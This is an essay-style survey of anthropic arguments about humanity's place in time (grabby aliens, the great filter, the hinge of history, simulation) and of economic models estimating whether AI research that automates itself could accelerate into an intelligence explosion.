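Tristan Cook, the model's most detailed critic, accepts most of its structure. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, he treats the habitability of long-lived planets as uncertain and asks what we should conclude from being where we are. A deadline would make our date typical, but so would a lack of habitable planets around small stars. Under self-sampling (SSA), which favours hypotheses on which we are typical, his calculations strongly support the second explanation. In one test, he gave a prior probability of only 0.3 per cent to the hypothesis that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, and the update raised it to 55 per cent.

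Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues change reference class partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that are habitable for about as long, but call us early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets, including those that last a thousand times longer. We aren't especially early in the first group, because star formation is ending and nearly all of its members will have appeared within about 50 billion years.

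Suppose equal numbers of planets are habitable for 5 and for 50 billion years. With one hard step, 9 per cent of civilisations arise on the short-lived planets, but with six steps only one in a million do. Under SSA, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet favours one step over six by about 90,000 to 1, while the time Earth has left favours six over one by only about 2 to 1. The puzzle arises because many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets are each plausible alone, but together they make our position extremely improbable.

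In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023), the philosopher Walter Barta argues that the model's own reasoning counts against it. If expanding civilisations fill the universe, most observers should live in them, just as most should live near small stars if small stars are habitable. So if the absence of late planetary civilisations needs explaining, so does the fact that we are not members of an expanding one. Barta likens this to Toby Pereira's argument that, if artificial general intelligence were ever to exist, we would probably find ourselves being it. Hanson and colleagues can leave members of expanding civilisations out of the reference class, but Barta replies that one could equally leave out observers near small stars, which would remove the puzzle. He considers other ways out, such as expansion by machines that have no experiences, and finds them all unappealing.

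Self-indication (SIA), which favours hypotheses with many observers in our position, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. The table shows Cook's probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no expanding civilisations. The three columns use different prior beliefs about the number of hard steps.

| Assumption | Few steps | Middle | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
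| SSA, observers in civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Under SIA, civilisations like ours are common, and some of them expand. The SSA results are less firm because they depend on the possibility that small stars are uninhabitable. Someone certain that long-lived planets can support advanced life should conclude, even under SSA, that other civilisations will probably expand into the space we could reach. Evidence of complex life near a small star would therefore change the SSA figures a lot and the SIA figures very little.

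### Is the filter behind us or ahead?

SIA also worsens the outlook for civilisations like ours. In *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson notes that we can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and that none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. He calls whatever prevents this the great filter. It could act at any stage from the origin of life to the last step before expansion, and it must let through fewer than about one star in 10²⁰. That is a reduction of at least about 20 factors of ten. If a tenth of those factors lie ahead of us, our chance of expanding is under 1 per cent.

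Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that most of the filter is ahead of us. Her example has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the second stage. The filter may lie in any of three places, all equally likely at first, and in each case one planet reaches the last stage. The table gives the number of planets that reach each stage.

| Position of the filter | Stage 1 | Stage 2 (ours) | Stage 3 | Total |
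|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

If every planet has the same number of observers at each stage it reaches, SIA first weights the three cases by their total numbers of observers, 3 : 5 : 7. Once we learn that we are at stage 2, the weights become 1 : 1 : 3, so the probability that the filter is ahead of us is 60 per cent. With 1,000 planets instead of three, the weights become 1 : 1 : 1,000, and the probability is 99.8 per cent.

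SIA cancels the original doomsday argument but produces this one, because it favours cases in which many civilisations reach our stage. We see no sign that many get further, so most of them must stop.

SSA gives a less definite answer. In the example with 1,000 planets, it puts the probability of a filter ahead at only about 60 per cent. But the SSA result approaches the SIA one if the last stage holds vastly more observers than the others. Grace later wrote a thesis comparing three principles of this kind. According to its abstract, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), two of them reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of SSA varies with the parameters.

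*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* offers people who accept SIA a way to avoid the doomsday conclusion. It agrees that SIA counts heavily against a very large filter in our past, but argues that SIA favours still more strongly the hypothesis that at least a few civilisations survive and run enormous numbers of simulations of people like us. Most observers with our experiences would then live in simulations run by survivors, and we could infer little about our future from the stage we appear to have reached. Many people will find it harder to believe that we probably live in a simulation than to accept the doomsday conclusion.

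A civilisation that chose never to leave home would look the same from a distance as one that died out, so a filter ahead doesn't have to be extinction. Some disasters also couldn't be the filter. Cook points out that an AI that destroyed its makers might go on to expand, and we would see its expansion just as we would see theirs. Grace's argument therefore counts against a singularity that leads to visible expansion across space, whether by a civilisation or by its machines, but has no bearing on whether machines will surpass people in 2030 or in 2100.

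### Evolution as a proof of concept

The same selection effect weakens a popular argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI fairly soon, since even blind evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves on one planet in ten or one in a trillion.

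How rarely intelligence evolves matters most for anyone who hopes to copy evolution by brute force. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that matching the computation behind the evolution of intelligence on Earth would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, an engineer who reruns the process should expect to need about a trillion attempts. That adds 40 doublings of computing power, or another 80 years at one doubling every two years.

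Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument keeps some force despite the selection effect, but how much depends on which anthropic assumption is right. Under SIA, our existence favours theories in which intelligence evolves easily, because these produce more observers. Under SSA, the argument needs evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Our existence guarantees that our ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't require octopuses, crows or elephants to be clever. Shulman notes in slides on anthropic reasoning and AI that these animals' abilities evolved from an ancestor we share, something like a flatworm, so getting from there to their level was relatively easy. He sees three possibilities: human-level intelligence is also easy to reach, the step from clever animal to human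 was hard, or the common ancestor already had an unusually good brain design.

Carter's formula gives some reason to doubt that human intelligence was a hard step. With six hard steps, each should have taken about 770 million years on average. If the wait for human intelligence began with the first apes, some 25 million years ago, the chance that a hard step would be over so quickly is about 3 per cent. The wait may have begun earlier, with other clever animals, which would raise that chance. But if the hard steps came before brains, in the origin of life or of complex cells, intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe without being hard to build, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps.

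## 2019 to 2022: is it credible that we live at the most important time?

If intelligent life is that rare, the galaxy may stay empty unless people or their successors settle it, and the next few centuries on Earth could determine whether they do. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit drew this conclusion in a talk at Oxford in 2015. He had written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and he later called our time "the hinge of history".

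Parfit gave almost no argument for this. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, examined the claim in two works and found it very unlikely. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) is a forum post with a long public discussion underneath. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) is a chapter for a book on Parfit's legacy.

People commonly give two reasons for placing the hinge about now. On the "time of perils" view, people have weapons that could kill everyone but lack the wisdom to control them, and the danger will pass once they gain that wisdom or spread to other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, an invention, most often superintelligent AI, will let whoever controls it (or the AI itself) fix civilisation's values permanently. Many forecasts of a singularity this century imply one of these views, so any reason to doubt that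 the hinge is now also weakens those forecasts.

MacAskill defines how influential a time is by the expected good that someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should give now or save. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if the present offers opportunities that later times won't. Influence in this sense also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all later history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence. A singularity in 2045 wouldn't make us influential either if nobody could foresee how to affect it.

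### A prior of one in a million

MacAskill's main argument runs as follows:

1. Civilisation may last for a very large number of centuries, n.
2. Only one of them is the most influential.
3. Before looking at the evidence, we should think ourselves equally likely to live in any of them (the self-sampling assumption), so the prior probability that it is ours is 1/n.
4. To reach even odds, the evidence must favour our century by about n to one.
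5. The evidence is far weaker than that, so a mistake in our reasoning is more likely.

In 2019 he took n to be a million. The odds then start at 1 to 999,999, and the evidence multiplies them.

| Evidence favours our century by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 1% |
| 111,000 to 1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 50% |

The chapter counts people instead of centuries. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. By comparison, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance shifts the odds by a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

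People often rightly believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in this way, because bad reasoning would easily explain why people believe it. Events around us seem more important than distant ones, and people who want action to prevent extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in China, made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he urged the ruler to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

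Suppose that one of the past hundred centuries gave its people equally convincing evidence that they lived at the most important time. The rate of false alarms is then 1 per cent, so such evidence can multiply the odds that ours is the most important time by at most 100. In 2019 MacAskill put the probability that this century is the most important at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. That is far above one in a million, because he gave weight to several ways in which our time is unusual.

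### Priors that fall with time

Toby Ord objected in the discussion under MacAskill's post that no evidence was likely to overcome such a prior, and that the prior was wrong. Extinction would end history, and a permanent lock-in of values would leave later generations little to decide. If such an event has some chance of happening in every century, the chance that it first happens in a given century falls with time, because it may already have happened.

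Ord used Laplace's rule of succession to illustrate this. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of one this century. He preferred to measure time in human lives instead of centuries. By his figures, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent under a variant of the rule that he liked better. Evidence only 19 times as likely if the event happens this century as if it doesn't would raise a 5 per cent chance to 50 per cent.

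MacAskill replied that Ord's rule estimates the chance that a decisive event will happen, and breaks down when applied to the chance of being the most influential person. Under the same rule, the first human would have had a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever. If she knew there would be only three people, the rule would give them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4 even though one of the three must be the strongest. The result also changes if we start counting from the first mammals or the first computers. And the rule would have led us to expect a decisive event long ago. Ord conceded that it gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one.

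He defended the rule only for events that prevent their own repetition. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone has examined the dangers. Both men agreed that earlier people deserve more weight, but they disagreed about how much. That disagreement changes the prior by a factor of up to 50,000, a larger effect than that of any evidence either of them discussed.

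### When the future may be short

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply that the journal *Analysis* later published, keeps the self-sampling assumption but corrects how people apply it when the length of the future is uncertain. If N is the unknown number of centuries from now on, the prior is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities:

Pr(ours is the most influential) = E(1/N)

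The average of 1/N can be vastly larger than 1/E(N), which is one divided by the average of N. Suppose N is the number of centuries left, including this one, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that a million remain. The average of N is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of about one in 900,000. But the average of 1/N is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or slightly over 10 per cent. In Mogensen's example, which counts people, if there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion then alive are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from then on is at least 1 in 77,000.

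The correction is right, but almost all of that 10 per cent comes from the case in which humanity ends. If a million centuries remain, the prior for ours is still one in a million. MacAskill deliberately included a long future in his claim, because people who hold the time-of-perils view expect a vast future if we survive. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject. Parfit thought our time decisive because our survival is in doubt, and if we knew that humanity would last for a million centuries, preventing extinction in this century would not be urgent. Mogensen's reply therefore supports warnings of disaster more than it supports forecasts of a singularity followed by trillions of minds.

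### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that knowledge has kept growing, so we should expect people in later centuries to use our money better than we can. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of the age or size of the universe, and thought slavery natural. She would have done better to pass her money on to us than to try to improve the distant future herself.

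Carl Shulman disputed the recent part of this trend in the same discussion. Good, Turing and von Neumann had already considered the dangers of thinking machines, and scientists of their time worried about engineered plagues. He thought 1960 might have been a much better time than now to work on such risks, because founding a field achieves more per person than enlarging an existing one by 1 per cent. MacAskill agreed that his claim about what people could have known a few decades ago was too strong and "probably just wrong".

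Mogensen's deeper objection is that whether to give now or save depends on the difference between what spending and investing achieve. If both have risen together since 1600, the trend gives no reason to wait. The distinction between the two is also unclear, since MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. The argument also assumes that we have more influence than every generation before us, which is itself very improbable under self-sampling.

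### Growth that can't last

We can use what we know about our century to judge how influential it is. MacAskill lists several features that set it apart, none of which requires a view about AI. Everyone lives on one planet, messages cross it almost instantly, and the population is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread over many stars, so any one group controls a larger share of the whole. He thinks the strongest reason for calling our time influential is its very fast economic and technological growth.

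Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, developed this point in 2021. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be larger than today's by a factor of:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

He then counts the atoms in the galaxy. He takes a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 × 10¹² Suns of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms each, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element:

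(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰) / (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

Every atom in the galaxy would have to support about six economies the size of today's. After 10,000 years the figure would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ economies per atom, and most of the atoms would still be out of reach, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The result hardly depends on the count. A thousand times as many atoms would allow only 350 more years of growth. (The argument goes back to a 2009 blog post by Hanson.)

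In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answers the obvious objection that people can create more value without using more matter. He describes a deliberately absurd case in which the best second of someone's life is worth a year of the whole world's output, every atom in the galaxy becomes a person, and every second of a year is that good for all of them. Growth of 2 per cent would reach even this total in about 9,000 years. (He puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this changes the date by only about a century.) He doesn't claim to have proved that such growth is impossible, but he asks why anyone would expect a trend a few centuries old to continue for another 10,000 years.

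At most about 82 more centuries can therefore grow as fast as ours, which makes this one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. That greatly weakens MacAskill's prior of one in a million. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century is one of these, and each is equally likely, the chance that it is ours is about 1 in 820.

The calculation gives much weaker support to a forecast that a singularity will come soon. Fast growth has to end, but it could end in an explosion, a collapse or a long slowdown. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, while one that grew by 0.1 per cent a year could keep growing for about 160,000 years. The end also doesn't have to be near. If it were equally likely to come in any of the 82 centuries, the chance of it coming in this one would be 1.2 per cent.

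Karnofsky thinks an explosion is more likely than a slowdown because growth has sped up over the long run, and he cites Roodman's curve. This argument is separate from the one about the rarity of fast growth, and it shares the curve's weaknesses. A gradual slowdown fits the record since the 1960s at least as well as an explosion does. The rarity of fast growth supports only the claim that such growth will end. It helps singularity forecasters because it means that steady growth forever is no longer the safe assumption that makes other forecasts look extravagant.

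### Is every alternative just as strange?

Karnofsky doubted for years that anyone could live at such a special time. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he explains why he no longer finds that doubt persuasive. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which people or their machines could settle the galaxy. A more cautious view, on which this takes 500 or even 100,000 years, also puts us at the very start of the galaxy's settlement, because 100,000 years is less than 0.001 per cent of the time since the Big Bang.

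A sceptic can argue that no one will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks this is more likely than not when he adds up all the possible reasons, but that near-certainty would take remarkable confidence about technology, extinction or the choices of everyone who comes later. If growth stopped permanently, our time would still be strange, because it would be part of the only burst of growth in the history of the species, lasting a few centuries.

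All this is a good answer to someone who thinks that nothing extraordinary can happen anywhere near us, but a poor one to someone who accepts that our era is special and asks why this century should be the decisive one. An era of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries, and if each is equally likely to be decisive, ours has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the transition takes 500 years, the chance is 20 per cent. Which figure is right depends on how soon the technology will arrive, which the forecast was supposed to establish.

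Early extinction, one of the alternatives, also looks less strange if we count births instead of years, as the doomsday argument does. It would make our position among all human births ordinary.

### Perhaps we aren't early

Someone who finds our position too improbable can also doubt that we are really in it. In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can simulate large numbers of conscious minds, or almost none of the survivors choose to simulate people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Let f be the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and N the average number that each of them runs. If every simulation contains as many people as a real history, then:

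simulated share of people = fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in 1,000 eventually runs a million simulations, 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom estimated that simulating every mind in human history would take up to 10³⁶ operations, which a computer with the mass of a planet might perform in a millionth of a second.

MacAskill's post argues that the more our time looks like the hinge of history, the more likely we are to be living in a simulation. Historians study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants would probably simulate the most decisive period most often. MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on this argument, and preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments that we live at the hinge are weak.

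Shulman replied that simulations needn't reduce the importance of acting at the hinge. Suppose someone there affects 10⁶⁰ future people and later appears in 10⁵⁰ simulations, where she affects only her own life. If she and her copies reason alike, they all make the same choice, and nearly all its effects come through the original. If she instead counts only what she alone can affect, she can expect to affect just 10¹⁰ people, because her chance of being the original is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The simulation argument therefore changes what she should do only under some theories of rational choice.

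The simulation hypothesis also has a serious drawback as an explanation of why we seem early, because it casts doubt on the evidence that we are. That evidence includes an empty sky and a young universe, which might only be features of the simulation. The computing trends behind the forecasts might be too, and whoever runs the simulation could stop it before 2045. The argument also doesn't help people who think a singularity is impossible, because it requires someone to have already developed enormously powerful computers.

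### Where the doubt should fall

The lock-in version of the claim that this century is the most influential requires four things to be true: machines surpass people within the century, the outcome fixes the values of everything that follows, that future is vast, and people now can foresee how their actions will affect it. MacAskill argues that anyone who finds the whole claim incredible has to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story of superintelligence. But we can't tell from the low prior which part of the story is false, since machines could, for example, surpass people in 2045 without fixing anybody's values for a billion years.

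A date for that event is an ordinary claim about technology, and direct evidence can establish such claims even when the prior is tiny. One commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that MacAskill's kind of prior would have made it almost incredible that life first travelled to the Moon during humanity's first million years. (Another replied that Ord's kind of prior would have made it surprising that it took so long.) We believe in the Moon landings because the rocks, films and radio signals would be extremely hard to explain if nobody had gone.

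A Copernican prior justifies asking for evidence that would be very unlikely if the forecast were wrong. Vivid scenarios and a feeling of historic change don't qualify, since earlier generations had those too. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 100 times more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong, would together raise a prior of one in a million to about even odds. But three arguments that share one assumption about growth may provide little more support than one. In 2020 MacAskill could fairly say that the case for a hinge in our time rested mostly on informal arguments, without data or extrapolated trends. By 2025, he and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years.

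The low prior probability that we live at the most important time contains no information about machines, so it gives no reason to move a well-supported date for the singularity from 2045 to 2450. If the evidence for a near date is strong, the remaining doubt should be about claims that can't be tested by measuring AI, such as how many people will ever live and whether anyone today can influence what happens to them.

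## From 2017: can AI research that automates itself run away?

For a century of technological progress to happen within a few years, AI research would have to keep speeding up as AI systems take over more of it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Economists had long studied that question for technology in general, and since 2017 they and AI researchers have adapted the equations from that work to model AI improving AI.

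### From economic growth to AI research

In the growth models of around 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. The economist Charles Jones showed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that this did not fit the record. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950, yet the economy was not growing any faster. He proposed that ideas get harder to find. With A for technology and E for research labour, his equation is:

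dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. It stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so if research labour grows at a rate g, technology grows at (λ/β)g. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

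Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) what happens when machines do some of the work, including finding ideas. As in Davidson's later report, growth can become explosive if machines do every task, but any essential task that still needs people holds it back.

To apply the equation to AI itself, let A be software efficiency, the amount of work that AI systems do with a given amount of computing hardware, or compute. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that compute is fixed. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, so E = kA, and:

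dA/dt = k^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = c A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with the exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. It is exponential if r = 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution for computer hardware. (He uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 in the notation used here and 1.5 in his.)

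### One equation, two futures

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. These values make r about 1.39. They take software efficiency to be doubling every 4.5 months when full automation begins. If that is the rate at the starting moment, the pace of progress after t months, relative to the start, is:

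1 / (1 − t/T), where T = 4.5 / (0.39 × ln 2) ≈ 16.6 months

In the model, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 15 months, when t is nine tenths of T, and becomes infinite less than two months later.

A small change in λ greatly changes the forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues that r is 0.83 for computer chess. Keeping β at 1.01 and lowering λ to 0.84 gives that value.

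| Months after full automation | Pace, r = 1.39 | Efficiency, r = 1.39 | Pace, r = 0.83 | Efficiency, r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 11 | 0.79 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 10 | 380 | 0.72 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 26 | 4,100 | 0.70 | 7.8 |
| 60 | – | – | 0.39 | 250 |

Each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last if r = 1.39, and about 13 per cent longer than the last if r = 0.83. Efficiency still rises 250-fold in five years in the second case, so progress could change a great deal even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

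Chan and colleagues themselves take the 4.5 months to be the length of the first complete doubling. This moves the point where the pace reaches tenfold to about 17 months, and Li and colleagues calculate that it moves the point where the model reaches infinity to 19 months.

A value of λ above 1 means that researchers working at the same time achieve more together than separately, but growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, β is 0.72 and the infinity comes after about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the individual values of λ and β determine how fast.

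The example also starts at today's pace, although full automation could raise the pace immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, an estimate they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Even if r were below 1, a jump of that size could make progress very fast for a time before it slowed.

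### How large is r?

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three fields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden had already estimated a similar value for computer vision. The table shows estimates that Tadepalli collects, along with Tadepalli's own for how efficiently AI systems run.

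| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's third range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central values favour acceleration, but the data can't rule out the opposite.

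The estimates also have faults that more data of the same kind wouldn't correct. Compute grew rapidly during the years they cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, work well only on very large systems. Some gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on more compute, which would make r too high for a future in which compute is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting how many people published papers in each field, and the count depends on where they drew the field's boundaries.

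Another problem is the definition of A. Most estimates use the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the compute needed to run each one. Better software may also produce smarter researchers instead of more of them, and many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Ord calls the standard model a "labour explosion" because its researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent.

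Tadepalli separates the two kinds of improvement. AI can do some of the many tasks that make up AI research. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute, and capability is the share of all the tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

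Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, the calculation uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

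Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. An explosion followed in 49 per cent of the draws, and in 37 per cent efficiency alone prevented an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from weak data. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result.

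In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even if people always do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. This weakens the conclusion many readers drew from Aghion, Jones and Jones, that nothing dramatic can happen until machines do everything.

### Can the experiments keep up?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A million AI researchers might achieve little without chips to test their ideas on. By one estimate for 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of released models.

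How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If it is high, a company with many researchers can get by with fewer experiments, for instance by choosing them better. If it is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so research could accelerate on fixed hardware. Their second model assumes that experiments must grow with the largest training runs to stay useful, and it gives an elasticity of about zero.

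More efficient software doesn't solve the problem in the second model. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth as much compute as the largest training run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better system with the same compute. Its largest run then uses as much compute as before. The smallest useful experiment does too, so the number of experiments the company can run doesn't change.

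Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already predict the performance of large systems from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might learn to do this better. Whitfill and Wu had only rough figures for research compute and wages. A company could learn more by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

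Data may also be a bottleneck, since developers may soon run out of public human-written text. Chan and colleagues point out that in mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training data, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. AI research has some of this advantage, since an AI system can change a program, run it and measure the result. Biology has much less, because experiments on living things are slow and expensive.

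### How strong is the loop now?

Estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how strong the feedback is today. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
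2. The second number is the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining the results of many tests.
3. The third is the increase in capability when software becomes more efficient. Their estimate is 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency raises the index by about seven points.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is above 1. With the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1/6.5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. That estimate, which makes the product about 0.6, is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

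For the loop to sustain itself, seven more points on the index would have to triple research productivity, but at present they slightly less than double it. With a loop of 0.6, each improvement still leads to another 0.6 times as large, so the whole series adds up to 2.5 times the first improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

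The 9 per cent is the least certain of their figures, because companies publish measures of AI use that don't translate directly into research output:

- Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.
- It also sorted its research and development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time. The share that AI does with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August.
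- OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI agent time for each human working day in mid-August 2026.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives roughly 4 times.

An eightfold rise in code can bring a much smaller rise in productivity. If writing code takes up a third of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, she can produce at most 50 per cent more. Agents may also run for days on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. But one good idea from an AI system could be worth more than thousands of lines of code.

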